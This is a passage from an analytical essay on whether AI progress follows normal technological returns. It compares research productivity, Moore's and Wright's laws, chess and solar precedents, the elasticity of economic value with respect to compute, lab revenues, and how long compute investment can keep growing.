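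Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the areas they studied. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily from the 1960s, while research productivity fell by about 5% a year. In medicine, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014 while research productivity fell fivefold, so the number of new drugs a year less than doubled. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one year in 2006.

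"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the whole US economy by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold but research productivity fell 41-fold, so growth slowed to a little over half its earlier rate. By its estimate, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. According to Nintil, a later study that applied the same method to firms in Germany and China also found that research productivity was falling.

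### Why constant growth needs growing effort

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an idea production function. The simplest version is

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*

where *A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *S* is the effective number of researchers and α is research productivity. If α were constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce exponential growth for ever, and 18 times as many would make growth 18 times as fast. Chip density would then have been doubling every 40 days or so by 2014.

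Since it wasn't, α must have fallen as the technology advanced. A common way to include this is

growth rate of *A* = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a technology *A* to keep growing at a constant rate, research effort *S* has to rise in proportion to *A*^β, so effort must grow β times as fast as the technology. In continuously compounded terms, chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, which makes β about 0.2.

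Solving the second equation gives the level of the technology in terms of *R*, the total research effort since the start:

*A* = (αβ*R*)^(1/β)

This is a power law, like the scaling laws for excess loss. When β is 0.2, the exponent is 5, so each doubling of total research effort coincided with a 32-fold rise in chip density. Ideas got harder to find, but each new one multiplied a much larger number of transistors than earlier ones had.

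*Draft for comment*, an essay on a forum about the study of progress, argues that outsiders have misread the 2020 paper and that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation. The second point is consistent with the formula, under which growth can continue at the same rate as long as effort grows fast enough.

If research effort levels off, progress slows gradually. If effort had been growing at a continuous rate *s*, then after *t* years of constant effort the technology's growth rate is 1/(1 + *st*) of what it was, so it halves after 1/*s* years. For chips, where effort has been growing at 7% a year, halving would take about 15 years.

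### Objections to the measurements

The chip result could reflect just one company, Intel, which dominates the industry's research spending. Intel increased its spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its own only 2.4-fold. Over roughly the next four years, AMD's processors became six times as fast on one test, while Intel's became only 1.5 times as fast. AMD started far behind and may have benefited from what Intel had learned, but the contrast suggests that Intel might have become worse at research.

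Nintil checked this by leaving out both companies. It counted only TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips for others, and the suppliers of manufacturing equipment, because their work is to fit more transistors into a given space. Their research spending rose more than 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. The wages of skilled workers nearly doubled over that time, so the effective number of researchers rose about eightfold. This was faster than the increase in the original paper, which was 18-fold over four decades.

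Other objections also reduce the size of the decline without removing it. A larger research staff may duplicate more of its own work, but productivity still fell when Bloom and colleagues tried correcting for this. Universities may have hired many people who contribute little, but this can't explain the decline in chip research productivity, because the chip data cover only industry. A single field may run out of good ideas while new fields open elsewhere, but figures for the whole economy, which include the new fields, also show a decline.

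The cause is less certain. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* disputes that returns on research are falling because ideas have become harder to find. One alternative explanation is that only the very best researchers produce useful ideas, so hiring more people achieves little. Another is that academic institutions have deteriorated. If either is right, steady progress has usually required exponentially growing effort but may not always require it.

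The most important objection for AI is about units. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, questions the use of the "level-log specification" as the benchmark. Research productivity in this sense is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so a doubling from 1,000 transistors counts the same as a doubling from a billion. By this measure, research productivity fell 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. If we instead count the transistors each researcher adds per year, it rose about 165,000-fold, because density rose about 3-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold.

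Bloom and colleagues concede that their question could be restated as whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is sensible for chips, because the industry planned for doublings. But this framing means their paper can establish diminishing returns to effort only in the unit they chose, not in every unit.

### Returns on computing power in other fields

Fields that use computers heavily are a closer parallel to the log-x charts of AI. Neil Thompson of MIT, working with Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, studied five: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. MIT News reports that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these areas. The researchers found that the power law economists usually assume did not fit. Results improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially, as o1's exam scores did.

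In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in computing power made three-day temperature forecasts more accurate by about a third of a degree. At that rate, an improvement of one degree takes about 1,000 times the computing power, and an improvement of two degrees would take about a million times.

Chess programmers have a similar rule of thumb, that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Ten times the speed then adds roughly 200 points. Between two otherwise equal programs, the faster one would take about 76% of the points. With 100 times the speed, it would take 91%. (The gains are smaller among today's best programs, whose games mostly end in draws.)

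The Elo scale uses the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so equal rating gains multiply the odds by the same factor. A player with a 200-point rating advantage wins about three game points for every one lost, and a player with a 400-point advantage wins ten. For chess programs, each tenfold increase in computing power adds a constant number of rating points and roughly triples the odds. Returns to computing power are therefore logarithmic when measured in rating points and follow a power law when measured in odds.

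The shares of 49% to 94% are less certain than they look, because computers got faster over the same years in which programmers found better methods, and it is hard to separate two causes that both grow steadily. Still, people in these useful fields kept investing for several decades despite logarithmic returns, which is good evidence that a method with such returns can be worthwhile.

The comparison is weaker on cost. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, a forecaster with a constant budget gets ten times the computing power in under seven years and 1,000 times in 20. Moore's law therefore provided much of the exponential input at no extra cost, while AI developers have had to buy most of theirs. Their training compute has grown about fourfold a year, but the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold a year, so their spending on compute must have grown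 almost threefold a year. With a constant budget, growth in compute would have contributed about a quarter as much to yearly progress.

### Wright's law

In manufacturing, the exponentially growing input is often the number of units made. Wright's law holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output, the total number ever produced. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, described the relationship for aircraft in 1936. As a formula,

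*c* = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*w*)

where *c* is the cost per unit, *Q* is cumulative output, *c*₁ is the cost when *Q* is 1, and *w* sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), which makes a straight line on a log-log chart.

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* has figures for solar panels. In 1976 the world had installed 0.3 megawatts of them, and panels cost $106.09 per watt. By 2019 it had installed 578,553 megawatts, and they cost about $0.38. Cumulative capacity had doubled 20.9 times and the price had halved 8.1 times. Dividing the second number by the first gives a *w* of 0.39. The price therefore fell by 24% with each doubling, because 2^(−0.39) is 0.76. (The page itself gives 19.3%, but its last step uses the wrong exponent. The average across published studies is about 20%.)

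On linear axes, this would look like steeply diminishing returns. According to the fitted curve, the first doubling took 0.3 megawatts and cut the price by $25 per watt. The last took about 289,000 megawatts and cut it by 12 cents per watt, so the price reduction per megawatt installed had fallen by a factor of about 200 million. Hardly anyone considers solar power a failed technology, because the panels were worth buying for their electricity and the lower prices kept opening up new uses.

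Wright's law also helps explain Moore's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and described a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially at a rate that depends on the technology. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *r*, Wright's law predicts that costs fall at a steady rate *wr*, so the two laws make the same forecasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both laws on historical data and found that they performed about equally well, since cumulative output usually follows a smooth exponential. A chart of cost against time can therefore hide an exponentially growing input, as Moore's chart of components did.

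If production stops growing exponentially, Wright's law implies that progress slows, while Moore's law implies that it continues at the same yearly rate. The answer depends largely on whether production lowers costs, since lower prices could instead be leading people to buy more. Our World in Data cites a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because of the war rather than because prices had fallen. Prices fell faster as production surged and more slowly after the war ended, which is good evidence that production matters. But Lafond and colleagues mention research on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially, so production is probably only part of the explanation.

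### Comparing AI with the precedents

Counted in doublings of density, chips improved linearly under Moore's law, by one step every two years. Critics can object that exponentially growing effort made chips exponentially better while giving AI only linear gains, but that contrast depends on the unit, as it does with time horizons.

A fairer comparison is how much the input grew each time the output doubled. The chess row uses the rule of thumb above, and the AI rows use figures from earlier sections, with training compute growing fourfold a year.

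| Technology | Input | Output | Growth in input per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Research effort | Chip density | 1.14× |
| Language models | Training compute | Time horizon | 1.5× to 2.2× |
| Chess programs | Computing power | Points won per point lost | About 4× |
| Solar panels | Cumulative capacity | Watts per dollar | 5.9× |
| Language models | Training compute | 1 / excess loss | 35× to 90× |

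Measured by time horizon, AI has done better than chess and solar power but worse than chips. It has done much worse than all three when measured by excess loss. The time-horizon row overstates compute's contribution, because reinforcement learning, better algorithms and longer thinking also contributed. The chip row doesn't have this problem, because research effort covers nearly everything the industry did to improve density.

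AI's returns would fall short of Moore's law under almost any choice of unit, but Moore's law is an unusually favourable precedent. The table shows that AI's returns are not far outside the normal range. A technology can need several times the input for each doubling and still transform an industry, as solar panels did.

The precedents that defenders cite are unrepresentative, because chips and solar panels are famous for having kept improving. Our World in Data notes that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. A technology picked at random would usually not have improved exponentially. AI's record since 2019 is a good reason to group it with chips and solar panels, but that record covers a few years, while theirs cover more than four decades.

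The largest difference between chips and AI is how fast the inputs have grown. Research effort on chips took about four decades to rise 18-fold. AI training compute, growing fourfold a year, rises that much in just over two years. The method of Bloom and colleagues would count spending rather than calculations, but spending, which almost triples each year, also rises 18-fold in less than three years.

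Nintil sees little problem with exponential research budgets because populations, economies and successful companies also grow exponentially, and research is very unlikely to take up a large share of national income soon. That is reasonable for a budget that grows by 7% a year, but not for one that nearly triples each year, since no economy grows nearly that fast. The history of technology therefore supports the defenders' view that AI's returns are normal, but also the critics' doubt that its inputs can keep growing as they have.

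### How earlier runs slowed

Moore's law slowed on some measures of progress before others. According to Nintil, transistor counts were still rising exponentially in 2020, while the other measures, such as the speed of a single processor core, were still improving but more slowly. People could therefore disagree for years about whether Moore's law had ended, depending on which measure they used. The same could happen in AI if, for example, improvements in pretraining loss and time horizons slow at different times.

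The industry also ran into physical limits. MIT News notes that standard silicon technology limits how small transistors can get and how many will fit on an affordable chip. Fields that had relied on computing power getting cheaper then had to pay for more of it, find better methods or accept slower progress. Weather forecasters found a better method in AI models trained on decades of past weather. From about 2022, these models began to match the best conventional forecasts on many measures, with far less computing power per forecast. They still depended on conventional simulations for much of their training data, because the records of past weather combine simulations with observations.

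The US economy slowed because its research effort, though still rising, did not rise fast enough. Wartime manufacturing slowed when the orders stopped. Progress did not end abruptly in either case.

AI could slow much faster than these precedents because its inputs have been growing much faster. Algorithmic efficiency could in principle keep improving if compute stopped growing, and the idea production function gives a rough estimate of how quickly those improvements would slow if research effort levelled off. If efficiency has been improving steadily while effort has grown almost threefold a year, in line with spending on compute, the pace of efficiency gains would halve about one year after effort levelled off, compared with 15 years for chips. If effort has grown only 1.5- to 2-fold a year, which is dprkay's guess for research staff, the pace would halve in 1.4 to 2.5 years.

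Freezing compute would cut AI progress to between 31% and 44% of its former pace if efficiency gains continued undiminished. On this model, those gains would soon diminish unless research effort kept growing in some other way. AI systems that do research could supply that growth without more staff if, on a fixed supply of chips, their work improved or needed less compute at a fast enough rate.

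## Whether economic value rises faster than capability

AI developers' spending on compute has grown almost threefold a year, and someone has to keep paying for it. Solar power survived steeply diminishing returns because people wanted the electricity and each fall in price brought in more buyers. Investment in AI could likewise hold up if each gain in capability is worth much more than the last. Economists call this relationship convex because value plotted against capability curves upwards.

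In *Three Observations*, Altman calls the value to society of linearly rising intelligence "super-exponential" and therefore expects investment to keep growing. Ord says only that financial returns might scale well. In his Forethought essay, he adds that if they scaled better than linearly, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Neither estimates how steeply value rises with capability.

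### How steep the curve has to be

Take logarithmic returns, with the constant left out for simplicity:

*K* = *b* ln *C*

Suppose that value *V* grows exponentially with capability, at a rate λ:

*V* = e^(λ*K*)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

*V* = *C*^(*b*λ)

The exponent *b*λ is the elasticity of value with respect to compute, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which value rises when compute rises by 1%. If ε is above 1, doubling compute more than doubles value. If ε is below 1, value still rises but less than doubles, so the return per dollar falls.

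Suppose tenfold compute buys one unit of capability. Each unit must then multiply value more than tenfold for returns to increase:

| Each unit of capability multiplies value by | Elasticity | Doubling compute multiplies value by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 2.46 |

If economic value only doubled with each step in capability, it would grow far more slowly than compute. Each step between the early GPT models took 70 times the compute, so value would have had to rise more than 70-fold per step to outpace it.

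The elasticity also doesn't depend on the unit used to measure capability. Doubling every number on the capability scale doubles *b* and halves λ, so their product stays the same. Altman's claim therefore has a testable consequence even without a unit of intelligence.

Taken literally, "super-exponential" means that the elasticity keeps rising. If *V* were e^(λ*K*²), the elasticity would be 2λ*b*² ln *C*, which eventually passes 1. This can't last, because even with an elasticity of 1 and compute growing fourfold a year, a company's yearly revenue would grow from $70 billion to more than $100 trillion, close to the world's entire output, in a little over five years.

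### The best size when returns diminish

An elasticity below 1 doesn't make compute a bad investment, but it does limit how much is worth buying. Let *V*₀ be the value that one unit of compute produces and *c* the price of a unit. The profit from *C* units is

*V*₀*C*^ε − *cC*

Profit peaks where one more unit adds exactly as much value as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ε*V*₀*C*^(ε−1) = *c*

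and solving for *C* gives the best size:

*C* = (ε*V*₀/*c*)^(1/(1−ε))

Suppose ε is 0.5, *V*₀ is $20 million and *c* is $1 million. The most profitable purchase is 100 units, which cost $100 million and produce $200 million of value. At 400 units, value and cost are both $400 million, so there is no profit. When ε is above 1, small purchases lose money, but beyond some point profit grows without limit, so a company should spend either all it can or nothing. Ord's small group of all-in investors fits this case.

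Multiplying both sides of the derivative condition by *C* shows that spending at the best size equals ε times the value produced. The best size also grows as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency, value depends on *AC*, and the best level of spending rises in proportion to (*A*/*c*)^(ε/(1−ε)). On the figures Ord uses, *A* triples every year and *c* falls 1.4-fold, so *A*/*c* rises 4.2-fold:

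| Elasticity | Yearly growth in the best level of spending |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.1× |
| 0.30 | 1.85× |
| 0.42 | 2.8× |
| 0.50 | 4.2× |

An elasticity of about 0.42 would therefore justify nearly tripling spending every year. If chips got cheaper but algorithms stopped improving, the same elasticity would justify spending growth of only 1.3-fold a year. The case for scaling requires algorithms to keep improving and value to be convex in capability, but it doesn't require increasing returns to compute.

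### Reliability and winning the market

Value may rise steeply partly because customers can't use unreliable work. Suppose a botched task costs a customer five times as much as a successful one earns. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) per task. At 80% reliability it loses money, so nobody uses it. It is worth 0.1 at 85%, 0.4 at 90%, 0.7 at 95% and 0.94 at 99%. In percentage terms, value grows fastest just after the agent becomes usable. It quadruples between 85% and 90% but rises by only a third between 95% and 99%. Across a whole economy, value keeps rising steeply only if each improvement makes agents usable for enough new kinds of work.

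Competition between developers can also make revenue rise faster than capability. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen used this kind of market to explain the earnings of superstars. When everyone can buy the same recording, a slightly better singer can take most of a rival's sales. A developer can likewise serve millions of customers with copies of one model. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of economic development, applies the effect to whole countries. Where consumers can easily substitute one good for another, GDP depends disproportionately on the highest levels of productivity.

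But the revenue a company takes from a rival is not a gain to society. Suppose the best model takes 80% of a $100 billion market and the runner-up takes 20%. If the runner-up doubles its compute and takes the lead, its revenue rises fourfold, an elasticity of 2, while total customer spending stays at $100 billion. Both companies can have good reason to spend heavily even if their combined spending brings in little extra revenue.

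### Products that one mistake can ruin

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a single error can destroy most of the value. It is named after the components whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks, and a worker of skill *q* preserves, on average, a share *q* of the product's value. If all the workers are equally skilled, expected value is proportional to *q*^*n*.

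With ten tasks, increasing *q* from 90% to 95% raises the expected value from 35% to 60% of the maximum. Firms also give more equipment to workers who rarely waste it, which enlarges the difference. If capital earns a third of income, wages rise with the 15th power of *q*, so the same improvement multiplies them by 2.25.

Kremer also looked at production in stages, where the best workers end up in the last stages because a mistake there destroys the most work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, leaving the face and hands to him. By the same logic, customers might use cheap models for early drafts and pay a large premium for the best model at the end.

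Whether this is enough to give increasing returns to compute depends on how fast errors fall. If they fall like excess loss on the re-fitted 2022 law, as *C*^(−0.178), the elasticity is about 0.178 times the average number of mistakes per product. It exceeds 1 only while there are more than 5.6 mistakes per product, when fewer than about one product in 275 has no mistakes. Returns are therefore already diminishing by the time the products are good enough to sell.

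The measured growth in METR's time horizons implies that errors fall much faster. If they did, economic value would grow faster than training compute until somewhere between 31% and 55% of products succeeded. But better algorithms and reinforcement learning also contributed to the growth in time horizons, so it can't all be attributed to training compute.

In Kremer's model, value also grows because more skilled workers take on more complex products. This removes the ceiling on value but doesn't necessarily make the elasticity large. If a flawless product is worth an amount proportional to its number of tasks, the best number of tasks is about 1 divided by the error rate. Value then rises only as fast as the error rate falls, so the elasticity under the 2022 law is again 0.18.

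Kremer's theory also fits AI less well when work is easy to check. Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, but with a reliable checker, many attempts by a weak model can replace one attempt by a strong one. The premium for quality should therefore be smaller on such work.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The best-developed argument against convexity is that slow tasks limit what fast ones can contribute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model output *Y* as a combination of tasks *Y*ᵢ:

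*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In a weak-link model, σ is assumed to be below 1, which makes every task essential. Even with an infinite amount of every other task, output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest one.

With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the sum of 1/*Y*ᵢ. If AI speeds up one of ten equal tasks tenfold, output rises by 10%. A hundredfold speedup raises output by 11.0%, and an infinite one by 11.1%, so further improvement at the same task soon adds almost no value.

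The same formula gives a very different result when AI takes over more tasks. If it performs *m* of the ten without limit, output is 10/(10 − *m*) times its original level:

| Tasks that AI performs without limit | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× |
| 1 | 1.1× |
| 5 | 2.0× |
| 8 | 5.0× |
| 9 | 10.0× |
| 10 | Unlimited |

Output has diminishing returns to how well AI performs one task but increasing returns to how many tasks it can perform. An employer who can automate nine tenths of a job still needs a person for the rest, which limits output until the last tenth is automated too. Weak links therefore imply small gains at first and potentially enormous ones at the end, which partly reconciles this model with Altman's claim. Critics ask how long the period before the large gains will last and who will pay for compute until then.

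Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy supports the emphasis on new tasks. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. In their simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns, but if automation everywhere proceeds as it has in the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060.

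These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and describe one of its measurements as heroic, because it relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. Earlier the same month, Coey (2026) responded in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* to projections that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. By July, the fastest scenario discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) had growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The disagreement is about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the formula can't determine.

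*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a task that might remain for people. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### Longer tasks at a constant wage

Time horizons seem to offer a simple measure of value. If labour costs $120 an hour, an agent that completes a two-hour task replaces $240 of labour, twice as much as one that completes a one-hour task. If value rose in proportion to the horizon, a tenfold yearly increase in the horizon would also raise value tenfold each year.

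But two one-hour tasks are also worth $240. A longer horizon adds value only by letting the agent do work it couldn't do before. Suppose an economy's work is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over tasks lasting from one minute to 2,000 hours. A five-hour horizon covers about 49% of the work and a 40-hour horizon about 67%, so an eightfold increase in the horizon raises the value of the work the agent can do by little more than a third. On this account, value rises with the logarithm of the horizon and is far less convex than Altman claims.

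Assuming a constant wage could be too pessimistic. Long projects may need rarer skills and pay more per hour, and an agent that can finish a project alone saves the cost of managing it. The even spread of work across task lengths is also hypothetical. Still, anyone who uses growth in time horizons as evidence of growth in value needs an estimate of how much work there is at each length.

### Experiments on workers and model size

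Merali's experiments come close to measuring the elasticity directly, at least for people who use AI as an assistant. The earlier one, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), gave 300 professional translators 1,800 short tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, by 16.1%, so the elasticity of earnings per minute is about 0.06. Less skilled translators saved much more time, 21.1% compared with 4.9% for the more skilled.

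A later, larger experiment with the same main title, Merali (2025), gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes. Having any AI model raised their earnings per minute by 81% before bonuses. But a tenfold increase in compute cut the time taken by only about 6%, an elasticity of roughly 0.03. That estimate is uncertain, because if compute had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 31% of the time.

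On the analytical tasks, quality rose with compute only when models worked alone. They gained about half a point on a seven-point scale with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people with an AI model averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they had. People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse, so with the strongest models they were the weak link, in Jones and Tonetti's terms.

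The experiments are therefore strong evidence against increasing returns when a person does short tasks with a chatbot. They are much weaker evidence about agents that replace the person, because the participants had to use a chat interface with few tools.

A small elasticity can still justify a large budget. The best level of spending equals the elasticity times the value produced, so if AI-assisted workers produced a hypothetical $5 trillion of output a year, an elasticity of 0.03 would justify spending $150 billion a year on compute. But that level would grow by only about 5% a year, so today's rapid growth in spending would make sense only until spending reached it.

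Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. This figure is the product of the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the labour share (57%) and the average productivity gain on those tasks (175%). But the method requires the cost saving rather than the productivity gain, and someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the labour. Using 64% lowers the estimate to about 7%.

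### Revenue and compute at OpenAI and Anthropic

Company accounts show much higher elasticities. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, compares the company's computing capacity with its annualised revenue (the latest pace of sales extended to a full year) in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. From 2023 to 2025, capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts and revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

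Anthropic's accounts became public when it filed to sell shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when revenue was only $1.163 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) makes the same comparison for the third quarter. The elasticities below are the logarithm of the growth in revenue divided by the logarithm of the growth in compute:

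| Company and period | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 9.5× (power capacity) | 10× | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8× (spending) | 14× | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.8× (spending) | 12.3× | 1.6 |

OpenAI's figures are weak evidence about convexity because its capacity includes the chips that serve customers. A company with twice as many customers needs about twice as many of these chips even if its models never improve, so revenue can rise in proportion to capacity, an elasticity of 1, without any gain in capability. Power is also a loose measure of compute. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the elasticity with respect to calculations was probably lower. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster, but revenue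 also pays for compute, and it isn't clear from the two series which caused the other.

Anthropic is better evidence for the defenders, because its revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute. Between the two half-years, its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2.01 to $0.55. Its net revenue retention was about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Better models are a natural explanation, but cheaper inference, new products and customers' growing experience with agents could also have contributed.

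Some of Anthropic's growth may have come at a rival's expense. Sacra, a company that researches private firms, estimates that between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion and Anthropic's from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%, but the two companies' combined revenue grew by only 75%. We would expect this pattern in a market that favours the best product, so a single company's elasticity probably overstates the industry's.

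### Revenue without profit

Rising revenue pays for more compute only if it exceeds costs. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to figures from an audited statement that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from press reports.

Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter of the latest seven, and then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss reflects the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares, so it is a poor measure of how the business performed.

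Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that Anthropic's margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Costs on this basis therefore rose by about 54% in three months, while revenue rose by 47%. One quarter with unusually expensive compute doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that the margin can shrink even when the elasticity over a year is well above 1. Anthropic is also due to pay $69.8 billion under its computing contracts by the end of September 2027, slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the latest level, so it needs its sales to keep growing.

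Competition could make it harder for economic value to rise faster than capability. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the effect was modest, but it could grow if cheap models keep catching up with expensive ones.

### Gains that go to users

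A price cut lowers a developer's revenue without lowering the value of its product. If a company would pay up to $1,000 for an agent's work and the price falls from $500 to $50, the developer loses $450 and the customer gains it, but the work is still worth $1,000. Altman expects something like this, since he compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. This would be good for society but risky for investors, because the companies that pay for the compute could capture very little of the value even if it rises at a sharply increasing rate as capability improves.

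Users' gains can also be much smaller than the improvement in the models. Suppose AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, and coding makes up 36% of the work behind a software release. In the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, releases rise by only 30%, because reviewing the code, testing it and deciding what to build take as long as before.

The profits of companies that use AI are a poor measure of these gains. If every company in an industry saves the same amount and competition forces them to cut prices, customers receive the savings and profits stay the same.

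## How long the inputs can keep growing exponentially

AI's inputs can't keep growing exponentially forever, no matter how profitable AI is, so premise 3 is true. The open questions are when growth in compute will slow, by how much, and how much that will slow AI progress.

### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than the fourfold rate used so far. Epoch AI estimated that developers had increased compute since 2018 by multiplying the number of chips by 1.69 each year, chip speed by 1.41 and the length of training runs by 1.53.

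To see what can continue, it is more useful to split the growth by what sets its limit:

| Source of growth | Latest yearly rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | The size of the economy |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | No clear limit yet |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | About nine months |
| One developer's share of the world's AI chips | 1.3× | 100% |

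The last rate compares OpenAI's computing power, which grew about fourfold in 2025, with the world's stock of AI chips, which tripled. The four rates multiply to 4.7-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. The match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods and don't account for how a developer divides its chips between training and other work.

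Growth from either longer runs or larger shares can reach a limit. While chips and algorithms improve this quickly, a run of more than about nine months produces a worse result than one that starts later with better equipment and methods. On current trends, Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around May 2027, though this could happen as late as 2029.

Labs have more room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

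Once both sources run out, only investment and better chips remain, and growth drops to about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is growing at the same rate, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* supports a drop of this size, finding that the hardware behind leading runs was growing 2.4-fold a year while the world's stock of Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold. On that estimate, the share of chips used for a single run had hardly grown, so the 1.3 in the table is the least certain of the four rates.

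If investment stopped growing too, only the 1.49-fold improvement in chips would be left.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year total between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Epoch AI puts AI investment by all companies at nearly $1 trillion a year.

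World output is about $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion and 10% is $12 trillion. If spending *S* multiplies by *r* each year, it reaches a target *T* after

ln(*T*/*S*) / ln *r*

years. With *S* at $1 trillion and *r* at 1.7, AI investment reaches 1% of world output in about four months and 10% in 4.7 years, around the middle of 2031. Allowing for 5% annual growth in world output adds about half a year.

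All investment, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output. If AI investment reached 10% of world output, it would be about two fifths of that total. Growth in AI investment will therefore almost certainly slow within five years, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

Individual developers spend less but would reach the same limit even sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, and that figure is quadrupling annually. At that rate, Anthropic alone would be spending 1% of world output in two and a half years and 10% in just over four.

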